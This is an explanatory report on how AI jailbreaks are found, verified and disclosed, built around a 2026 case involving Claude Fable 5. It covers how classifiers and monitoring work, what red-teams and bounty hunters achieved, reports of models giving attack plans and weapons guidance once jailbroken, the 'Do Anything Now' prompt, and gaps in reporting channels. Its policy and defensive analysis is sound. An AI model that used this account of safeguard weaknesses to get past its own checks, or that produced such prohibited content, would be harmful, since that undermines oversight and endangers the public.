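# How AI jailbreaks are reported to developers and governments, and how the claims are checked

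## What is a jailbreak, and how does it differ from a software flaw?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains behaviour the developer means to block. In June 2026, a report of a jailbreak led the US government to place export controls on Claude Fable 5, a leading model, and its developer, Anthropic, took it offline for all users for almost three weeks. The underlying problem remains. In November, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, had developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the safeguards on all four. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reported that the plans covered attacking an electrical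 grid and building an explosive.

### What stands between a request and an answer

A model's "guardrails" are several kinds of safeguard that developers use together. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists four: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

In safety training, also called refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Early jailbreaks easily got past this training. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a prompt from the first days of ChatGPT called "Do Anything Now", which users could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer.

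Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they score as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of them, one that reads what the user sends and one that filters the answer while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) introduced classifiers that read an answer together with the conversation that led to it, since an answer can look innocent on its own. To save computing power, a classifier that needs little of it screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The full system used a fortieth of the computing power of the paper's baseline and refused 0.05% of real traffic.

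Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same pattern in Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. A "probe" screens everything by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it works. Whatever the probe flags goes to a separate language model, and the two scores together determine whether the conversation is blocked. If it is, users on most interfaces get an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a notice of the switch. The block may come late. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on building software exploits, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average.

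Access limits determine which users get which safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and at launch Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending critical software. Finally, Anthropic monitors use after the fact. It keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days so that its staff can look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. Other leading developers rely on similar tools. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers classifiers and user monitoring and documents the known limits of each.

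A prompt that gets past refusal training may still be caught by a classifier, and one that gets past both may still be found in the stored traffic. Anthropic also counts custom software that drives the model, and chains of several AI agents, as jailbreaks. So the claim that somebody "bypassed the safeguards" is not very informative unless it specifies which safeguards, which version of the model, and what the model produced.

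### The safety margin

A classifier can't read a user's intentions from the words of a request alone. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where a program's maintainer and a thief may use much the same words to ask a model to find the program's weak spots. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should block "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes developing exploits. They should allow benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group, "low-risk dual use", falls in between, and Anthropic expects many of these requests to pass but still blocks a large fraction.

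Those blocked but probably harmless requests make up the safety margin. The developer accepts blocking them in order to catch more of the dangerous ones. The margin is like a fence set ten metres back from a cliff edge, where someone who climbs over is still on solid ground.

Developers choose how wide a safety margin to set. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than in any earlier launch, and reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The margin was much wider in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost all queries at launch. It expected many false positives and accepted that they would frustrate legitimate biologists, because misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

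Someone can get past a classifier without getting dangerous behaviour from the model. A classifier with a wide margin blocks more harmless material, which makes bypasses that yield nothing harmful more likely. A finder's report that a safeguard failed can therefore be accurate even when the developer truthfully replies that nothing dangerous came out.

However, the developer draws the line between the margin and the danger zone, and has an obvious interest in placing an embarrassing finding on the harmless side. The line also moves depending on what other available models can do. In Anthropic's scheme, finding a flaw in somebody's code is low-risk if those models can find the same flaw, and high-risk if they cannot. Nobody can tell which applies from the wording of the request, so checking requires a baseline comparison, which means giving the same task to other models and seeing what they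 produce.

### Minor, narrow and universal

Suppose a newspaper runs an AI assistant for its crossword readers. The assistant may explain the rules and discuss words, but it must not reveal answers to the weekly prize puzzle. As a precaution, the newspaper adds a classifier that blocks anything resembling a clue. The classifier blocks a reader's request for a five-letter wading bird, even in a week when the puzzle contains no birds.

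One reader rephrases the question and gets "heron". The safeguard has failed, but the reader could have found the word in any thesaurus, so this is a minor bypass, inside the safety margin.

Another reader finds a wording that extracts the answer to 14 across in this week's prize puzzle but fails on every other clue. This is a narrow harmful jailbreak because the reader has obtained something the newspaper really meant to protect, but only one piece of it.

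A universal jailbreak is a passage of text that, pasted in front of any question a model is meant to refuse, gets the model to answer. The same passage keeps working on new questions, so once it circulates, the model's refusals offer little protection.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) draws the same distinctions for real models. It rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do, and universal ones as the most worrying. It places every Fable 5 jailbreak reported up to 30 June 2026 in the minor category. Anthropic is an interested party, and US officials took a more serious view.

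"Universal" has no fixed meaning, so the strength of a claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak depends on the test used. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, perhaps in unrelated fields. Anthropic's system card uses the word only within cybersecurity, for a technique that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. Perez and Sharma set a stricter test: an attack had to draw out answers to all eight of their target questions, in detail comparable to what an unprotected model would give. No attack passed in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, which is attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. An attack that drew out only six of the eight answers would have failed this test, but could well have been universal by CNAS's definition.

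A jailbreak that works on many kinds of question may still fail on a long task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, attacked Fable 5's safeguards around the time of its release. According to the findings it gave Anthropic, its testers took only a few hours to get answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it through a whole long task.

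### How the software industry handles a flaw

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should not allow, such as reading private files or taking control of a machine. The word "vulnerability" causes confusion in the Fable 5 case because the jailbroken model found vulnerabilities in other software. Over several decades, the industry has settled on a routine for handling these flaws, called coordinated disclosure.

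Someone who finds a software flaw first reports it privately to the company that makes the program. The company's engineers reproduce the flaw, usually by running the same version with the same input and seeing the same failure. They write a fix and send it to users, and then the finder and the company publish details of the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe the traditional arrangement as an embargo of a few months, during which the finder could still privately warn other affected parties. Both find and report jailbreaks themselves, and want AI companies to adopt the same arrangement.

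When a software flaw affects many companies, someone has to coordinate their response. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has collected reports, arranged fixes among vendors and helped publish advisories once the fixes are out. Under this arrangement, no single company can keep a finding secret permanently.

A published software flaw normally receives a public identifier called a CVE number. In *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security company Zafran, Keller calls these numbers the industry's common language, because they let defenders match a warning from one firm with a scanner or patch from another. Most of these flaws also get a severity score under a system called CVSS, which helps an organisation with hundreds of unpatched flaws decide which to fix first.

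The routine is based on the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more from published flaws than attackers do. Anthropic notes that the US government has taken the same position for the vast majority of cases.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recommends that people from traditional security think of a jailbreak as the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability. The comparison is roughly fair, because in both cases the finder knows something that could hurt people, and the developer needs to hear it before criminals do. But the routine for handling software flaws depends on several assumptions that are not true of jailbreaks.

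Engineers can often check a software exploit mechanically, because the same input usually gives the same result. In Anthropic's exploit-building test, the model attacks a fixed build of Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a program confirms whether the attack worked. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that succeeds once may fail on the next try. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, therefore reports the strength of safeguards as a probability. For requests about chemical weapons, it gives the chance of a break in one attempt as 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

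A jailbreak that rarely works can still succeed if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attacker with a 1.4% chance per attempt has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts, and one with a 5.7% chance needs about 12. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and developers may notice them trying, so these figures are rough. They do show why one failed attempt to reproduce a jailbreak proves very little, and why one success is weak evidence of how often the technique works.

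The system being tested also changes without notice. Software has a version number, but the name "Fable 5" covers a model plus classifiers and standing instructions. Anthropic updates those classifiers and instructions on a separate schedule, and they differ between products. Anthropic describes its published results as a snapshot of early June 2026. Someone who tries a reported prompt two weeks later may be testing different safeguards or reading an answer from Opus 4.8.

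An engineer can usually fix a software flaw by replacing the faulty lines of code, but a jailbreak rarely comes from a faulty line, so the developer retrains or adjusts a classifier, or trains the model itself further. After the June report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

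How long such repairs take is disputed. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programmes are therefore the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 repair took less than three weeks, which supports their view for a single technique. It is much weaker evidence about the general weakness, which is probably what Google has in mind. Deploying a fix is easier for AI developers than for software companies when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because a new classifier protects every user at once and nobody has to install anything. Developers lose that advantage once they release a model's weights for others to download.

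No one can show that a fix for a jailbreak is complete. CNAS explains that a model learns from examples which requests to refuse and which to answer, and it can only approximate the boundary between them. More and better examples improve the approximation, but some requests will always fall on the wrong side. Software is never free of flaws either, but a good patch can permanently fix a particular flaw, whereas retraining a classifier only makes a particular jailbreak rarer. Anthropic accepts that full robustness is probably impossible, and its system card set a more modest target, that Fable 5's classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing organisation FAR.AI, similarly examines how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. Developers can measure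 and increase both the cost of a jailbreak and the time it takes.

Jailbreaks and software flaws differ most in the harm they cause. A software flaw typically lets an attacker into a system, and the system's owner is the victim. A jailbreak gives the user a capability, without necessarily letting anyone into a system, and the victims, if there are any, may never have used the model. Keller blames this sort of mismatch for the lack of an agreed equivalent of CVE numbers in AI, because the existing classifications assume a defective product.

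So the seriousness of a jailbreak depends on its uplift, meaning what it lets someone do that other available tools don't. Once the newspaper has printed the solution to its prize puzzle, a jailbreak that reveals the answers provides no uplift, even though the assistant behaves as it did the day before. Proposed severity scales for jailbreaks include one from the Frontier Model Forum, which grades capability gain among other things. Ferreira (2026) likens it to CVSS in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

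Judging uplift requires knowing what attackers can already do and which other models would help them, which a software company's security team may not know. CNAS proposes that in the United States, CAISI assess new jailbreaks together with the National Security Agency, the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. They would run a standing process to reproduce each newly reported jailbreak, along with variants of it, and try the attack on other developers' models.

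## Who finds jailbreaks, and what can each finder know?

Those who find jailbreaks include developers' own staff, outside testers paid by the developer, government institutes, independent research groups, companies that use a model or compete with its developer, and hobbyists. Their access to the model varies widely. A member of the public sees only the finished product and often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a classifier. Testers with deeper access may get the model before release, see what the classifiers flagged, or run the model with its safeguards off. Running it without safeguards helps them tell whether the safeguards blocked a task or the model couldn't have done it anyway.

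Much of this work is called red-teaming. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, note that AI red-teaming usually takes place with the developer's collaboration, and that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for judging results. Two teams can therefore both report that a model resisted their attacks, even if their tests had little in common.

### The developer's own red team

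A developer's staff have the most access. They can remove the safeguards, automate their attacks and try again as often as they like. To test Fable 5, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that does not refuse requests. The attacker tried to steer Fable 5 through short hacking tasks, with up to 400 turns per run, and could rewind the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their default safeguards. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so a failure probably meant the safeguards had worked.

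OpenAI has used far more computing power for this kind of search. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports over 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one GPU for about 80 years.

Developers have a good reason to find jailbreaks before launch, because those that outsiders find later are more embarrassing and more dangerous. But developers also want to launch, and they decide when to stop searching and which results to publish. A developer's report of a serious jailbreak in its own model is therefore easier to believe than a report of finding none, which needs outside support.

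### Paid testers and bounty hunters

Some of that support comes from outsiders the developer pays. They are less invested in the launch, but the developer still chooses their tasks, their access and the model version they attack. For example, the firms Anthropic hired to test Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards mostly worked on Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, instead of on Fable 5 itself.

Their results varied with the time they spent and the tasks they attempted. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to create ransomware and failed. Trajectory Labs got the model to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox, but needed five days to adapt a method the firm had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards. It also got the model to do several simpler tasks, but those methods did not work on other tasks. A third firm, ALICE, found that the classifiers blocked borderline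 requests inconsistently, but could not get the model to complete any of the assigned tasks.

A bounty programme brings in more people by offering rewards for successful jailbreaks. Anthropic and the testing company Gray Swan ran two for Fable 5. The public programme, again on the stand-in, had drawn about 100,000 attempts by 5 June 2026, which Anthropic estimates at roughly 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal one. In the private programme, on Fable 5 itself, 2,000 submissions produced no successful jailbreak of any kind. Because nobody was earning rewards, Anthropic then added hourly pay to keep the participants interested.

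Anthropic acknowledges that these contests were harder for participants than a real attack might be. Participants had no API access, so they could not connect their own programs directly to the model to run highly automated attacks. They also could not rewind a conversation after a block, as Anthropic's automated attacker could. A criminal with an ordinary API account would face neither restriction, though Anthropic might notice the attempts and close the account.

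### How much 1,700 hours can show

Anthropic's best-known result of this kind is in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues on a series of classifier systems. The eight target questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and other language models graded the answers against a list of details. The researchers called an attack universal if it produced at least half as much detail as an unprotected model on each of the eight questions, and "high-risk" if it did so on more than five.

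The final system, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, withstood about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours with one high-risk attack and no universal jailbreak. The high-risk attack took 30 hours to find. The results for all four systems were:

| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Of which universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
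| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

High-risk attacks fell from about 19 to five per million attempts. But testers made only 198,000 attempts on the final version, less than a third as many as on the previous generation. If the final version had been no better, that many attempts would have produced about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with about a one-in-three chance of producing none. This estimate treats attempts as independent, which they are not, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards along the way. Finding no universal jailbreaks is therefore fairly weak evidence that the final version was better, and the fall in high-risk attacks is only somewhat stronger evidence.

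The hours support a similar calculation. If testers of a given skill find a universal jailbreak once every *T* hours on average, the chance that they find none in *H* hours is e^(−*H*/*T*). For 1,736 hours, that chance is below 5% if *T* is less than about 580 hours. So the January result is good evidence that such testers would need more than 580 hours on average, which is about a week and a half of full-time work for a team of ten. That much work is a real obstacle for a lone amateur, but much less of one for a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

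The calculation also assumes that all testers are equally effective per hour, which the researchers' own results contradict. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage version in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Government institutes

UK AISI employs experts of this kind. It often gets access to models before release, and it can combine manual and automated attacks. It has no product to sell, but it depends on developers to keep giving it access, and the public often learns of its findings through the developer's own system card.

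OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited content on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent and uses tools. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check the final ones because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI provided.

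The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI changed before launch. OpenAI also reports that its final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from separate campaigns by other outside testers. That is reassuring about the attacks those testers had already found, but it gives little indication of how long a skilled team would need to find a new one.

According to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones. UK AISI found these jailbreaks despite OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching, which suggests that even a very large internal search cannot replace a skilled outside team.

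UK AISI also tested the launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It made quick progress but could not reliably complete long tasks. UK AISI warned against using the time it spent to compare Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models, so this result does not show that Fable 5 was harder to break than GPT-5.5. It called its findings interim, and said that the testing window was short and that it had needed to adapt its methods substantially for long tasks. CNAS concludes from the two results that better automated attack techniques made jailbreaks easier to find in 2026.

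### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Independent groups can test a model without the developer choosing the tasks or approving the results, but they usually work with the public product and can't see inside it. For example, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, tested models in June and July 2026 through the APIs that paying customers use. It also campaigns for better safeguards and published a proposed minimum standard with the results, so it has an interest in the subject, though not in any one developer's success.

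In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the same attacks on four leading models. They collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which could be combined in over 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. They tried each combination on harmful requests about chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks.

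To save money, the researchers tested in three rounds. They first tried each combination on eight requests per area, and only those that succeeded on at least half went on to a second round of 24. The researchers then tried the combinations that passed that round on all 72 requests in the area, and counted any that succeeded on at least 75% as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
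|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs are estimates for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random. Someone starting from nothing would pay more. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of a universal jailbreak for those two models, because the researchers never found one.

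Skill made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and about 2%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to either model.

The jailbreak counts are probably too low. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 of the automated graders' judgments by hand and found that the graders had missed about 24% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted about 2% of failures as successes. The leaderboard is good evidence that Grok's and Gemini's safeguards were easier to get past than those of the other two, but it does not measure how much harm would follow, because the researchers did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate or gave any uplift.

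The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show only that these models withstood a fixed set of widely known techniques. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they describe as powerful but too expensive to run at this scale, and they did not test long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that its result is "not a certificate of safety".

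FAR.AI's researchers also tested GPT-5.5, in the week of 29 June, and found no universal jailbreak. UK AISI had taken six hours to find one that spring. OpenAI's changes to the safeguards may explain some of the difference, but the method may too, because UK AISI's experts could adjust their attack as they went and FAR.AI's toolkit could not. For GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI again found no universal jailbreaks, while UK AISI reportedly found them in every round of testing before launch. A report that no universal jailbreak has been found is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the testers looked, how skilled they were and what access they had.

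### Customers, rivals and hobbyists

Customers sometimes find jailbreaks while using a model for ordinary work or checking whether it is safe to deploy. They know their own systems well and may notice behaviour that a tester with a fixed list of tasks would miss. Rivals may have excellent security researchers, but they also gain if a competitor's model looks unsafe. A company can be both customer and rival, as Amazon is to Anthropic. Besides Amazon's finding, CNAS mentions reports that several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5.

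A finding can be correct even if the finder has a commercial motive, and others can check a rival's jailbreak by trying it themselves. But customers and rivals normally see only the public product, so they can't know whether the developer's monitoring would have caught the activity later. With some extra work, they can measure uplift by giving the same task to other models.

Hobbyists typically work with the public product too, and many publish at once because being first earns them a reputation. Their posts can be useful, since anyone can try a prompt that is posted in full, but they can also be misleading. When an outside researcher published an alleged bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available in public sources. Fable 5 passes blocked requests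 to a weaker model, so a finder could easily mistake the weaker model's output for Fable 5's.

VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* identifies the researcher as Pliny and distinguishes getting a model past its own refusals from defeating a separate safety classifier. A hobbyist may sincerely believe they have done both. Anthropic can check its records to see which model produced an answer and which classifiers were triggered, but outsiders can't, so they have to take its word for what it found.

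### Did any tester find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5?

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026) that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. It cited thousands of hours of red-teaming by its own teams, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations. Three days earlier, it had reported UK AISI's partial success in the system card.

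The two do not strictly conflict. Anthropic's statement defined a universal jailbreak as one that broadly bypasses the safeguards and unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities", and the system card's definition was even stricter. UK AISI's jailbreak worked on single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but not reliably on complete long tasks. UK AISI did not call it universal in the findings it gave Anthropic. It might well qualify as universal under CNAS's looser definition, described earlier.

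Even so, the statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak gave a more favorable picture than the system card, which reported that UK AISI had, in two or three days, made substantial progress toward one. UK AISI was still testing when Fable 5 launched, and was working on changes that it thought might make the attack succeed on complete tasks.

Another claim in the statement is harder to reconcile with the system card. Anthropic wrote that the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced either "entirely benign responses" or minor findings that gave no uplift specific to its Mythos models. But UK AISI had described jailbreaks that sometimes enabled "multiple steps of malicious agentic tool-calls". Anthropic's claim could still be right if weaker models would have carried out the same steps. The findings in the system card include no comparison with weaker models, so they don't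 show whether this is the case.

### Newer models

There is less outside evidence on the models released since September 2026. UK AISI's publications list, as of 25 November, included no jailbreak tests of these models, though it did include a September test of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Gray Swan's tracker, described earlier, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

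Anthropic reports that it has not found evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. This differs from its June claim, which was about universality, or how many requests a jailbreak unlocks. Severity also depends on how dangerous the answers are, so a jailbreak could work across a wide range of requests and still fall short of critical.

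## Where can a finder report a jailbreak, and what protects the finder?

Where a finder can report a jailbreak depends on which company made the model and what the jailbreak is about. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the leading developers' reporting channels for the magazine AI Frontiers and concluded that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report one. Gleave runs FAR.AI, the group behind the leaderboard. FAR.AI also tests models for several developers before release.

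### Why security bounties leave jailbreaks out

AI developers run bug bounties that reward outsiders for reporting software flaws, but these usually exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic has a bounty on HackerOne, a platform that manages such programmes for many companies. The rules it posted there in May 2026 exclude jailbreaks and harmful answers because the programme is for flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code.

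OpenAI gave a fuller reason in a 2024 version of its security bounty rules on Bugcrowd, another such platform. It wrote that safety problems in models are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked finders to report them through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. Google's argument that jailbreaks need long-term work is similar.

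In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that could cause harm but are not security flaws. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that someone else's AI agent will read, so that the agent leaks data or does something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope as well, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and that it can fix in discrete steps. It rules out jailbreaks that only make a model rude or produce information anyone could find with a search engine.

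Bounties can work for jailbreaks when the target is fixed, so the claim that jailbreaks don't suit them is only partly convincing. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required a single prompt that would get answers to five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI can tell whether a prompt has done that, even if the fix takes longer than patching a line of code.

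### The programmes that accept jailbreaks

In July, OpenAI made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that forbids them to discuss what they find. Under the April terms, the NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for new universal jailbreaks that draw detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Only accepted participants see the questions. Anthropic grades the answers on an internal rubric, so a finder can't work out beforehand what a jailbreak is worth. Participants get free access to a version of Anthropic's latest model with the current classifiers, which they may use only for authorised red-teaming. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong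 to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to discuss a jailbreak outside the programme, even one that has already been fixed.

Anthropic also launched a HackerOne programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned to service. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as much more open than usual.

| Programme | Jailbreaks accepted | Who can submit | Payment | Confidentiality |
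|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal, biological | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal, biological | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | NDA, including fixed jailbreaks |
| Anthropic Fable 5 programme | Cybersecurity | Anyone | None | No NDA, but finders agree the timing of publication with Anthropic |

Finders in the Fable 5 programme may also report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it isn't clear that the two biology bounties allow this. They attribute the difference between Anthropic's programmes to outside pressure, saying that Anthropic badly needed to show it had a credible process for cybersecurity jailbreaks after the US government intervened over Fable 5.

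That is plausible, but safety is also a reason for more secrecy in biology. A jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on another company's model, where someone could use it to get help with a weapon. But that risk is equally a reason to let the finder warn the other company, so it can't justify an NDA that leaves the finder unsure whether they may do so.

The Fable 5 programme offers no payment, which is odd because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, Anthropic itself has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may be tempted to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

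A finder who won't sign an NDA can still write to Anthropic, but it is unclear which address to use. The HackerOne rules give one email address for jailbreaks, and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives a different one. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page also has a form for universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats. Because of this form, Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report jailbreaks concerning biological, chemical or nuclear weapons seems too strong for biology at Anthropic.

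Commitments on response times are vaguer. In both of its security policies, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but it sets no deadline for fixes. It is unclear whether the promise covers jailbreaks, since both policies exclude them but still invite people to report them by email. OpenAI's announcements of its safety and biology bounties give no response times.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

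Google sorts attacks on its models' prompts into four categories, and its vulnerability programme accepts reports of three. According to *FLARE-AI*, a study of reporting systems for AI flaws (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Google directs reports of prohibited content elsewhere. For jailbreaks, Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting options. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. A user can also report an answer as illegal, on a form where Google warns that it may take no action. Neither option has a place to describe the technique. This is a serious gap for a universal jailbreak, because a developer that sees only one bad answer may block that answer and miss the technique that produced it.

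Meta and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes too. SpaceXAI asks people to email problems with its models to a safety address instead. Barton-Cooper emailed that address in October 2025 with a universal jailbreak and redacted screenshots of the model giving step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Neither survey covers Microsoft's channels. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked at disclosure and bounties in its Summer 2026 index. In the risk assessment category, it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The category is broader than jailbreak reporting, which may be why Google's grade matches those of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose channels are much better.

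### What a safe harbour covers

To test for jailbreaks, a finder has to ask a model for prohibited material, which breaks the developer's usage policy. The developer could close the finder's account or, in principle, sue. In ordinary security research, companies address this problem with a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

Anthropic promises in its disclosure policy not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy. But the policy covers technical flaws in Anthropic's websites and apps, and it excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Someone who jailbreaks Claude and emails the result to Anthropic, as the policy invites them to, therefore has no clear promise of protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers across the industry so often exclude jailbreaks from the standard security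 channels that such promises, known as safe harbours, may not apply to them.

The policy gives limited protection even to research it covers. Anthropic alone decides whether a finder acted in good faith. It promises not to take legal action but doesn't mention leaving the finder's account open. Its promise can't bind prosecutors or other companies.

The conditions include confidentiality. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have its written agreement, and it sets no deadline for its answer. It also says that it fully supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. A finder who publishes without that agreement may lose the safe harbour.

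Accepted participants in Anthropic's biology bounty are in a better position because the company has explicitly authorised them to attack the model it provides. But they must accept the NDA, so a finder who wants clear permission to test biological jailbreaks has to give up the freedom to discuss the results.

Some evidence of a jailbreak is illegal to possess, regardless of the reason. Longpre and colleagues discuss sexual images of children, real or AI-generated, which many legal systems prohibit without considering the holder's intent. A finder who saves such an image to prove that a safeguard failed, or attaches it to a report, may be committing a crime, and no company can waive criminal liability. Few of the 12 reporting systems in the study gave finders any guidance about this.

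### What happens after a report

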